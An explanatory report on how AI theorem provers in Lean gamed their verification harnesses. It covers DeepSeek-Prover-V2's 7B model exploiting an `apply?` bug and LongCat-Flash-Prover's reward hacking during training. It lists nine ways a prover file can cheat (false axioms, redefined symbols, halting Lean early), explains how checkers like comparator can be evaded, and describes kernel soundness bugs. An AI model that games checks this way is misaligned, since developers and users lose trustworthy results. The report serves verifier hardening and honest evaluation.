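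Users confirmed three faulty proofs: one miniF2F solution and the two PutnamBench solutions in the appendix, which came from the 7B model. They also rechecked all 439 published miniF2F proofs (217 test, 222 validation) and found no other faulty ones. Another proof seemed to fail at first, but only because it needed about 18 gigabytes of memory.

The first version of DeepSeek's paper presented the 7B model's results as an unexpected success. Each model could write a proof directly or reason in ordinary language first. The table shows how many PutnamBench problems each model solved with 1,024 attempts per problem.

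| Model | Direct proof | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23 | 11 |
| 671B | 16 | 49 |

In direct mode, the small model beat one almost a hundred times its size. It also solved more than twice as many problems as when it reasoned first, although reasoning first helped it on ProofNet, the set of undergraduate exercises. It solved thirteen problems that the larger model had missed, which brought DeepSeek's combined total to 62. The paper described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` while the large one did not.

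Zhu suggested that the model had learned to exploit a bug. If all 13 extra solutions were exploits, the small model would have 10 left, close to its 11 in the other mode. That fits his explanation, but the users could examine only the two proofs in the appendix.

DeepSeek revised *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) in the summer. According to August posts in Jiang's discussion, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says the 671B model's outputs do not show this behaviour. It also reports a lower PutnamBench score, 47 out of 658.

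The drop from 49 to 47 was due to errors in two formal statements, not to `apply?`. On 3 June Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify, a program that rechecks a proof and compares its theorem with a reference statement. He had also checked the formal statements against the original problems and found two with mistakes that made them much easier. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the count fell to 47. Other developers adopted the new figure, and *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, gives 47 as the record that its own model beat with 86.

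DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its published files, and the number solved in one category of validation problems fell from 18 of 18 to 17. One user concluded that the 671B model had written the proof, since the table described that model's results. But the first version of the paper suggests that the 7B model wrote it. According to that version, 220 of the 222 validation results came from the training process, in which DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, broke problems into smaller claims and a 7B prover tried to prove them. The 671B model added only two, both in another category.

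### Which checks would have caught it

On 5 May, Rute (2025) set out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* how DeepSeek should recheck its results. DeepSeek appeared to have relied only on Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, confirmed that the previous version's harness did this and expected that the new one did too. The table compares the four checks Rute discussed.

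| Check | Faulty proof in Lean 4.9.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Missed | Lean printed neither an error nor a `sorry` warning |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | Caught | Lean could not find the theorem |
| Run the compiled file through the kernel again | Missed | The file did not contain the theorem |
| Compare the theorem with a reference statement | Caught | No theorem had the required name |

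Rute calls rechecking with the kernel the gold standard in general, but on its own it would have failed here. The program that does this, lean4checker, rechecks whatever is in a compiled file, without checking that the file contains the intended theorem.

The axiom check is supposed to reveal a `sorry` by listing `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof. Here it exposed the problem through an error instead, when Lean reported an unknown name. A harness that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have accepted the proof, so it must also reject any proof for which Lean gives no axiom report.

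The bug in Lean 4.19.0 reverses the results for these two checks. Compiling the file produces an error, but the axiom check finds nothing wrong. A harness that used both checks would have caught the faulty proofs in either version. Zhu recommended using both, though he was not sure that this would stop the next exploit.

The most direct test is to compare the submitted theorem with a reference statement of what the prover was supposed to prove. Kim Morrison tried this with a program that Rob Lewis had written to mark students' Lean homework. Under Lean 4.9.0, the program reported that the theorem was missing, and under 4.15.0 it reported that the proof contained `sorry`. The comparison also catches changes to the meaning of a statement. One user redefined Lean's square root to return its input unchanged, then proved that 2 equals √2. SafeVerify rejected the proof because the theorem no longer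 matched the reference.

The reference must come from a trusted source, though. When a user ran SafeVerify on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, he took the reference statements from DeepSeek's own files and replaced each proof with `sorry`. That was enough to find a missing theorem, but it could not have shown whether DeepSeek had changed a statement. The user acknowledged that the method was not safe in general.

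Moving to a newer version of Lean would have avoided this bug but created compatibility problems. When another user ran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems the proofs cited.

None of these checks would reject DeepSeek's solution to the CombiBench problem about repeating words. According to the revised paper, the model used the contradiction in the faulty hypotheses, and a proof from contradictory hypotheses is valid.

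### Why training reinforces an exploit

DeepSeek used two training methods that reinforce accepted proofs. In one of them, expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, and DeepSeek adds the accepted proofs to the data for the next round of training. If the model "solves" a new problem with an exploit, that exploit becomes a training example.

In the later reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and each receives a reward of 1 if the harness accepts it and 0 if not. In its standard form, GRPO then scores each proof by how far its reward r lies above or below the group's average:

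$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes a proof with a positive A more likely and one with a negative A less likely. If the harness accepts a share p of the group, each accepted proof gets

$$A = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

When 16 of 32 attempts at a problem succeed, each success scores 1. When only one succeeds, it scores √31, or about 5.6. This helps a model learn from a rare correct proof of a hard problem. But when a problem is beyond the model's ability, the only output the harness accepts may be an exploit, which then gets the same large score.

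The calculation uses only the harness's verdict, which is the same for a valid proof and an exploit, so this process doesn't require an intention to deceive. DeepSeek also gave the model an extra reward early in training for keeping to the planned series of smaller claims. A proof could earn that reward too if it followed the plan and used `apply?` to close a claim that the model could not prove.

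Rute asked why the model had not used `apply?` everywhere if the command could "solve" anything. One possible answer is that the exploit needed two parts. `apply?` on its own normally triggered the `sorry` warning and earned no reward, and an unresolved type level on its own produced an error. If each appeared by chance in one proof in a thousand, independently of the other, only one proof in a million would contain both. Training would have little to reinforce until the model happened to write such a proof, but could then make the combination common.

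The evidence that this happened is good but indirect. The first version of the paper reports that the 7B model used `Cardinal.toNat` frequently. Zhu saw no mathematical reason for this, and Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs. Counting such proofs at successive stages of training would show directly whether they became more common.

A user who replied to Rute's list advised developers to use the strictest available check in training as well as in the final evaluation. Strict checks are slower, and training may involve millions of proofs. But if developers find an exploit only at the end, they can remove the false points from the score, but the model will already have learned to use the exploit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend using the strictest possible verification in the reward.

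### How much the scores changed

The bug barely affected DeepSeek's main results. The miniF2F test score stayed at 88.9% because the faulty proof was in the validation half. The validation score fell from 91.0% to 90.6%. On PutnamBench, the 671B model lost two points because of misformalization, not the bug.

The claim about the small model was weakened far more. The 13 extra solutions had raised the combined total by more than a quarter, and DeepSeek chose the two appendix proofs to illustrate the supposed skill. Such proofs need especially close reading because an exploit is most likely to stand out on problems that a stronger model could not solve.

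### The ProofGate audit

*ProofGate*, a later audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, covered 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. They ran each proof with the library version that its prover used and inspected the axioms. None depended on `sorry`. All 438 DeepSeek proofs also passed the strict rule, which permits only a minimal set of axioms. That count equals the original 439 files minus the one that DeepSeek withdrew, so the perfect result applies to the corrected release. The audit did not cover the 7B model's PutnamBench solutions.

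Under the strict rule, 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 used `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that this tactic requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the small kernel, and that compiler bugs have allowed proofs of `False`. The 11 statements may well be true, and Kimina-Prover might have found other proofs if its developers had banned the tactic. Without the 11 proofs, its score on the 244 test problems would fall from 80.7% to 76.2%, a much larger change than the `apply?` bug made to any of DeepSeek's miniF2F scores.

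Yang and colleagues also estimate that 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items have formal statements that do not match the English. They used a language model to compute embeddings of the two texts and measured how similar the embeddings were. This is weak evidence about any single problem, since a missing hypothesis may change only a few words. The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts found in another project, but the two methods could still flag different problems. Ospanov and colleagues checked all miniF2F pairs by hand and found mismatches in more than half, so the estimate depends on what counts as a mismatch.

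The International Conference on Machine Learning website lists *ProofGate* without naming a track or workshop, so it is unclear how closely reviewers examined it. The axiom results are the most reliable part because anyone can repeat that check on the public files, and the DeepSeek figure agrees with what Lean users had found in May 2025.

The audit also included Goedel-Prover-V2, but there were no proofs to check. Its published miniF2F "proofs" were the benchmark's own statements, each still ending in `sorry`. The model is public, so outsiders could generate new proofs and test those, but they cannot check the proofs behind the published score the way Lean users checked DeepSeek's when they found the faulty file.

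## LongCat-Flash-Prover: reward hacking measured during training

The Chinese company Meituan noticed its prover learning exploits during training, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports how much of the prover's apparent success came from them. With DeepSeek's small model, Lean users had to infer from a few published proofs that training had taught it to use an exploit.

### What the model could edit

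The prover has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active at a time. For each training problem, it receives a formal statement and uses Lean's feedback on its drafts to write a file that should prove the statement. The harness originally checked that the file compiled with no errors and no `sorry`, and that the target theorem had its original statement. A file that passed both checks earned the reward.

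The model could edit everything around the target theorem. It needs some of this freedom because long proofs depend on helper lemmas. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to prove that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 also divides the sum of the divisors of n. The model first states lemmas showing that 3 and 8 each divide the sum, then combines them. But the surrounding text also determines what the target theorem means and whether Lean processes it.

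The LongCat team found nine kinds of cheating and illustrated them on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025^n − 15^n. The task is to show that S contains every positive integer. A cheating file might do any of the following:

- Replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.
- Tell Lean to stop reading before it reaches the theorem, whose text stays in the file.
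- Declare a false axiom and derive the theorem from it.
- Declare a contradictory hypothesis that applies to later theorems in the file.
- Switch off Lean's safety checks, so that a proof can rely on itself.
- Add commands or notation that change how Lean reads the text or that hide its errors.
- Redefine a function in the statement. If powers always equal 0, the difference is 0, which every number divides.
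- Change what a symbol means for natural numbers. If "divides" is always true, every positive integer counts as a divisor.
- Change a definition on which the problem depends. If the file defines the year as 15 instead of 2025, the difference is again 0.

An axiom check would catch the false axiom but not the last three, because those files can use only permitted axioms and still validly prove a different statement. Comparing the theorem's text would miss them too, since the text has not changed. Catching them requires comparing what the theorem means after Lean has processed the whole file, including the definitions it uses.

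### The surge at step 80

Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that the harness accepted jumped. The team investigated, found the exploits and wrote a program that parses each file into a syntax tree and compares it with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

The team then compared two models on 1,024 training problems. One had continued training with the old reward until step 100, and the other had trained with the repaired reward until step 96. The table shows how many outputs passed as they added each check.

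| Checks applied | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Parsed file also passes inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The stricter check rejected 713 of the 999 outputs (about 71%) that the old checks had accepted from the first model, and 203 of the 702 (about 29%) that they had accepted from the second. The check for changes to the target theorem had removed only four of the first model's outputs, so almost all of its reward hacking left the theorem's text unchanged.

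The old checks wrongly put the reward-hacking model 29 points ahead of the other model, while the stricter check puts it 21 points behind. Someone choosing by training reward would have picked the model with 286 acceptable proofs over the one with 499.

The gap is far too large to be sampling luck, but it comes from one training run. The team gives no corresponding figures for step 80, so the table doesn't show whether the cheating model got worse at genuine proofs or just failed to improve. It may also have cheated on problems it could have proved. The figures come from training problems, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised a benchmark score.

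### Why cheating displaced honest attempts

An exploit can spread even when the model can solve some problems without it. For this stage of training, the team chose problems that an earlier model had solved in some attempts but not all. They trained the model with a variant of GRPO, the DeepSeek method that scores each attempt against the others in its group.

Suppose the model makes 32 attempts at one problem. In 16 it tries to write an honest proof and succeeds five times. In the other 16 it uses an exploit, which always works. The harness accepts 21 of the 32. By the formula in the previous section, each accepted output scores √(11/21), or about 0.72, and each rejected one scores −√(21/11), or about −1.38. The average for an exploit is therefore 0.72, while the average for an honest attempt is

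$$\frac{5 \times 0.72 - 11 \times 1.38}{16} \approx -0.72.$$

Training discourages honest attempts on the whole, even though almost a third of them produced valid proofs. The next group will contain more exploits, so failed honest attempts will score even lower. This kind of growth starts slowly and then accelerates, which would fit the sudden surge, but the team does not report how often each exploit appeared at each step.

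### Could the stricter check reject honest proofs?

The 29% that the check still rejected after the repair could be leftover cheating from before step 80, but some of it could also be honest work that resembles cheating. Mathematicians often define notation to shorten a long proof, and they declare instances, which are facts that Lean looks up automatically. For example, a proof may record that 7 is prime so that library theorems about primes apply. Cheating files use the same commands to change what a symbol means, so a rule that bans the commands would reject honest proofs too.

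*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not report a test of how often the check rejects honest proofs, but the table allows a rough limit. If all 203 rejected outputs from the second model were honest, which is a generous assumption, the check would accept only 71% of honest outputs. At that rate, the 286 accepted outputs from the first model would represent about 402 honest ones. The other 597 would still be exploits, or 60% of everything the old checks accepted. This estimate assumes that the two models' honest proofs are similar, which may be wrong because only the second model had trained against the check.

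The inspection may also be too lenient in places. Its nine patterns do not include `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code. A proof sketch in the paper uses this tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, and a harness that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would reject a proof completed from that sketch.

The team could measure both kinds of error by running the same outputs through a checker that compares compiled theorems, such as SafeVerify or the newer comparator, and asking Lean experts to read the files on which the checkers disagree. Language models would be a poor substitute for the experts. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, Lean forum user GasStationManager (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to judge proofs without running Lean. Both found the gap in DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof, but both also rejected a valid proof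 because they could not follow its tactics.

### Noticing an exploit sooner

The LongCat team noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped. An exploit that spread gradually might have looked like ordinary progress. A year earlier, GasStationManager had proposed testing for exploits deliberately by mixing statements known to be false into the training problems. If the harness accepts a proof of one, it is faulty. A developer could also include both a statement and its negation and check whether the model "proves" both.

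Testing provers on false statements, as CASC's soundness tests do, would probably have exposed the false axioms and the files that stop Lean early, since those exploits work on any statement. But Rute replied that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, so the false statements would have to look plausible. GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard every model caught this way might end up with models that cheat only on the other problems.

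As a compromise between speed and strictness, Rute suggested that developers use a fast checker during training, periodically run a strict one to look for exploits, and check every published result with the strict one. On LongCat-Flash-Prover, periodically checking a small sample would have shown the two pass rates diverging as it happened.

### What follows for other provers

The team says the two old checks are the ones used in the existing open-source evaluation pipeline. If other developers trained or scored their provers with nothing stricter, their harnesses had the same weaknesses, and their published scores need rechecking. Developers can allow this by releasing the proofs.

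The 71% figure does not show that any of another prover's accepted proofs are false. The weakness affects a score only if the model writes files that exploit it, which depends on how long the model trained, on which problems, and how freely it could edit the file. Meituan's Lean server builds on the one made for Kimina-Prover. When GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina's published miniF2F proofs, the only failures were 11 `native_decide` proofs, the same number as in the ProofGate audit. According to o3's output, one of these used the tactic to count the elements of a small set, which suggests that it was harmless.

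Clean published proofs support the score they accompany, but they don't show what the same model would write on harder problems, where honest attempts fail more often.

### Benchmark statements that the team replaced

For its final scores, the LongCat team kept the stricter check on whether each file proves the intended theorem. It also changed some of the benchmarks, replacing official formal statements that it found did not match the English with translations written by its own model. The description of the evaluation does not include the number of replacements.

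This helps explain how the prover's miniF2F score could exceed the maximum possible according to Ospanov and colleagues' audit. Repairing an impossible statement is reasonable, but the prover helped write the problems it was tested on, so a translation that accidentally made a problem easier would raise its score. The team's consistency check relies on votes from two language models, and Ospanov and colleagues had found that an automated judge accepted many translations that experts rejected.

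The comparison with rival provers is also uneven, because many of their scores come from other developers' reports and may be based on the original problem statements and a different harness. With 32 complete proofs per problem and no tools, LongCat-Flash-Prover scored 84.4% on miniF2F, against a reported 88.1% for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. With tools and sketches, it scored 93.9%. Readers can't tell from these figures how much of either gap with Goedel-Prover-V2 comes from differences in the problem statements. The team could settle this by listing the statements it replaced and reporting a separate score on the problems it left unchanged.

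### Restating the question as the answer

When a problem asks for an answer, a prover can also earn reward by restating the question, as it can on miniF2F-v2c. For example, when asked for all real numbers x with x² = 4, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4". An expert marking a benchmark can spot such answers, but during reinforcement learning the harness rewards them thousands of times before anyone reads them. The usual remedy is to compare each answer with a known correct one, which is only possible if someone has supplied one.

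*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the form of the answer instead. Another model first suggests several candidate answers. The prover receives them with a formal statement that has a blank for the answer, then writes one proof and lists the answers for which the proof should work. It may propose its own answer only if every candidate is a whole number or a finite decimal. Its answer must also be one, so it cannot propose an answer that merely restates a condition such as x² = 4.

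The restriction still allows new numerical answers, which helped the smaller of the two provers. When none of the candidates was correct, allowing new numbers raised the share of statements with an accepted answer from 6.6% to 22.3%. Lean accepted these answers, but some may be wrong answers to faulty statements. When the answer is a set or formula, the prover must choose from the candidates. The experiment compares allowing new numbers with allowing no new answers, so it does not measure how often an unrestricted prover would restate the question.

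Lin and colleagues also use wrong answers to find misformalizations. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two, the formal statement must be wrong. In one example, children share 12 sweets and each gets four, so there are three children. The translation required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. To find such cases, the researchers reward the prover during training with 2 for a proof that works for two different answers and 1 for a proof that works for one. A prover might exploit this by listing 2 and 2.00 as different answers, so they added a test for equal values.

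### Exploits during search

An exploit a model has already learned can also distort research on how to use the model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tests a search method on existing provers without training them further. In each of four rounds, the method picks a promising partial plan and suggests four next steps in English. With a budget of 32 attempts, it writes two complete Lean proofs for each suggestion.

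Each suggestion gets a reward between 0 and 2. Half of the maximum comes from a language model's rating of the step, and half from the share of its proofs that the harness accepts. To pick a plan n to extend, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest

$$Q(n) + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(n)}},$$

where Q is the branch's average reward and N counts visits. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose two equally visited branches both have a rating of 0.6, but one produced two accepted exploits and the other no accepted proofs. Their rewards are 1.6 and 0.6, so the search prefers the branch with the exploits.

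The researchers listed the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed any proof that depended on a missing proof. The table shows how this changed the results on 659 PutnamBench problems for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that had learned the `apply?` exploit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
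| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Without the audit, raising the number of independent proofs from 32 to 128 appears to solve five more problems, but four of those five proofs were exploits. After the audit, search still solves more problems than independent proofs, but its lead at 128 attempts shrinks from 26 to 15. Each figure comes from a single run. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger number of exploits to the search, and the similar percentages at 128 attempts give little reason to. They conclude that evaluations need "kernel-level auditing", meaning this axiom check on every accepted proof.

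They used Lean 4.15.0, a later version than DeepSeek's 4.9.0. In their printed example, Lean kept the theorem and listed the missing proof among its axioms, whereas 4.9.0 had dropped the theorem. The harness scanned the file for the word `sorry`, which `apply?` does not write there, so it might have missed these proofs even if Lean had printed its usual warning.

The same audit found no missing proofs in the accepted outputs of Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion parameters) or Kimina-Prover (7 billion parameters). It also found none in the outputs of DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks, so the exploit affected only one model's results on one benchmark. However, an axiom check would not reveal a redefined power function or a changed meaning of "divides", so the audit cannot rule out those exploits in any of the three models.

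## Lean's kernel bugs of 2026 and checkers built for untrusted proofs

The axiom check that exposed DeepSeek's exploit cannot catch a file that changes what "divides" means, so Lean's developers and users have built stricter checkers for proofs from strangers or language models. These checkers still rely on Lean's kernel, and in July and August 2026 people used AI systems to find several bugs in it.

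### What a stranger's file can do

People who check their own proofs mainly need protection from mistakes. A stranger's file is harder to check because it may contain malicious code. Authors can write new tactics and commands in Lean itself (metaprogramming), and Lean runs this code while it compiles the file. The code can write to the disk, so it could alter Lean or the statement the file is supposed to prove. It can also change the output of Lean's command for listing axioms.

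A file can change the meaning of a symbol without such code. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) describes a file that makes "+" stand for multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Neither an axiom check nor lean4checker finds anything wrong.

The usual axiom check runs in the same Lean session as the untrusted code. lean4checker and GasStationManager's SafeVerify instead recheck the compiled file, which catches theorems that the code added to Lean's records without a kernel check. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, makes comparator. Like SafeVerify, comparator checks the theorem against a reference, but it does not load the untrusted compiled file into its own memory.

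| Checker | What it verifies | What it trusts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom check | The theorem uses only permitted axioms | Trusts the Lean session that ran the file; misses changed meanings |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepts everything in the compiled file | Trusts that the compiled file is well formed; does not check which theorem it contains |
| SafeVerify | The kernel accepts the file, and the theorem matches a reference and uses only the three standard axioms | Trusts that the compiled file is well formed; does not recheck imported files |
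| comparator | The same properties, checked on exported text | Trusts the statement file and its imports, the sandbox and at least one kernel |

The *SafeVerify* documentation warns that the tool cannot stop an attack on the file system during compilation, so users may want to compile the file in a sandbox first.

Compiled files are risky because Lean maps them straight into memory. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, built a file with a malformed number that made the kernel's fast arithmetic give contradictory results. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the resulting "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. comparator rejected it because exporting the number as text turned it into an ordinary number, which broke the proof. GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify within six hours, but Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, replied that other malformed files could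 almost certainly do the same, and that the only consistent defence is not to load compiled files.

### How comparator works

Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the following steps:

1. The person who sets the problem writes a trusted statement file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solver supplies a second file that states the same theorem and proves it.
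2. comparator compiles the statement file in a sandbox. The sandbox lets the process read the computer's files but write only to the project's build folder and the folder for system devices.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled definitions and theorems as text.
4. comparator compiles and exports the solver's file in the same way.
5. It compares the theorem in the two exports, along with every definition on which the statement depends. A file that had redefined "+" in the statement would fail here.
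6. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
7. It sends the solver's exported definitions and theorems to Lean's kernel. The user can also have nanoda check them. nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

These steps protect the user only if the statement file is sound. The user must not have compiled the solver's file earlier on the same machine, because compiling it could have altered the statement file. Boris Alexeev, who checks AI-written proofs, objected that he often compiles parts of a solution many times before it is finished. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, suggested keeping the statement file somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. He considered comparator worthwhile even for people who had compiled the solver's file earlier, because he thought the AI systems of the time could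 not carry out such an attack.

comparator can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, but its documentation warns that solvers can game many such problems, for example by restating the question as the answer. Lean FRO therefore requires an additional check of every solution of this kind, by a person if necessary.

At the end of 2025, few developers seemed to use comparator. Thomas Zhu said Seed-Prover's developers had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. They first checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and for the final result they also compared the theorem with the original. The comparison rejected a few harmless proofs because a standard line at the top of the file had slightly changed the statement, so the developers inspected those by hand. By August 2026, Anthropic was announcing results about the Riemann zeta function with Lean proofs that, according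 to Lean FRO, passed comparator.

Some developers still relied on lists of banned words. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal statements labelled as unsolved conjectures. His harness rejected files that had warnings, extra axioms or any of 19 banned words. Lean users pointed out that it would miss redefinitions and recommended comparator. The only accepted proof was supposed to settle a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, but it proved a trivial bound that somebody had wrongly labelled as open. The proof would also have passed comparator, because no checker can determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem.

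### Would comparator have caught DeepSeek's faulty proofs?

The documented guarantees of comparator imply that it would reject the faulty proofs from the `apply?` bug, although an audit of Lean benchmarks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning says that comparator does not address the bug. Every theorem on the user's list must appear in the solver's export, match the trusted statement and pass the kernel. In Lean 4.9.0, the bug kept the theorem out of Lean's records, so comparator would find nothing to match. In later versions that keep the theorem, the missing proof shows up as a forbidden axiom.

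The audit is right in a narrower sense. The comparator tool does not repair the bug, so a faulty file would still compile without a warning. Running comparator on DeepSeek's original files would also be hard, because the tool and its export program must match the files' Lean version. Lean's developers began publishing matching releases only with version 4.27.0, whereas SafeVerify has a branch for 4.9.0.

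### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug as issue #14576. The Lean team proposed a fix an hour later and released a repaired version the same day. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

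The bug was in how the kernel processed inductive types, which are defined by the ways to build their values. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The type of trees then occurs inside the type of lists, and the kernel handles this nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If the contents of the nested type did not use a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the value that the file supplied for it. A file could put an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction.

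An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the front end checks the same expression and rejects it. Kumar's file used metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as an implementation error rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

comparator with Lean's kernel alone gave no protection, as Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the release notes for the repaired version, acknowledges. The proof was written in such a way that the malformed definition survived the export. nanoda did not have this bug, but its older version had an unrelated one, and the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the older nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model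 had seen Chen's report.

lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official code. Its agreement with the official kernel would have added little confidence here. Even separately written kernels are less protective than they seem, because someone who knows a bug in each can exploit both in the same proof. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps, since the forgery needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

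The bug did not arise in a benchmark run, and nobody has reported a prover gaining points from it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### More kernel bugs

Kumar's was one of five soundness bugs, meaning bugs that allow a proof of something false, that Lean's developers fixed within about a month.

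| Fixed in release of | Fault | Found by | Did nanoda accept the forged proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Undeclared variables could remain in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an older version, through another bug |
| 21 August | The kernel's answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam (OpenAI), with internal models | No |
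| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | Yes |
| 21 August | A memory counter could overflow | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | No |

Hulin's bug worked only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) points out that such code could already bypass the kernel's checks in cruder ways, and that comparator was unaffected because it runs the code separately. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains that other bugs still work after the export and can make comparator accept an invalid proof unless a second kernel catches them.

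A reasonable shortcut caused the equality bug. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same thing. Its test never accepts unequal expressions but sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and combined them. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it would also accept that a equals c, even if a direct test would have failed. That conclusion is mathematically correct, but the same comparison could now succeed at one time and fail at another. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) reports that a crafted file used this to create a definition whose type and computation rules disagreed, and then derived `False`. An OpenAI agent later wrote two separate exploits. Lean's developers fixed the bug by storing each comparison on its own.

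The proposition bug is more worrying than the memory bug for anyone who relies on two kernels, because both kernels accepted the same forged proof. The memory bug needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and affected only kernels built on Lean's runtime.

According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), the August bugs were found through adversarial testing with AI and needed deliberately constructed input to trigger. Neither these release notes nor the account of Hulin's bug mentions a benchmark run. The developers also added checks that reject malformed definitions even if another bug lets them through, and limited the size of the whole numbers the kernel will compute.

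In September the security company Trail of Bits published a different flaw, found while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, not in a benchmark run. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text, a logical definition and a compiled version. For a short piece at an enormously distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. `native_decide` trusts compiled code, so a file could prove that the piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction prove anything.

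The flaw was outside the kernel, and the forged proof depended on an extra axiom that any standard axiom check would reject. But a harness that permits `native_decide` would have accepted the proof in any stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. This is another reason not to count `native_decide` proofs without a separate check.

Lean FRO also encourages people to write more kernels. Lean FRO (2026) lists four: the official one in C++, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, which, like nanoda, is in Rust. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public website, compares kernels on a shared set of tests. The downloadable set has 140 files that a kernel should accept and 97 that it should reject. These tests can show that a new kernel avoids known mistakes, but finding unknown bugs requires new attacks or proofs on which two kernels disagree.

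### lean-eval

Lean FRO's benchmark *Lean Eval*, built around comparator, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution and both Lean's kernel and nanoda approve the proof. Before the August repairs, a forged proof based on the proposition bug could have passed because it fooled both kernels.

The problems on Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* are much harder than those in miniF2F. They include Mostow's rigidity theorem in geometry and Milnor's discovery of an "exotic" seven-dimensional sphere. The leaderboard asks for difficult problems that need at most about a page of new definitions and usually have a published proof in ordinary mathematical language. A prover can therefore score by translating a known argument into Lean, which is valuable but different from discovering a proof.

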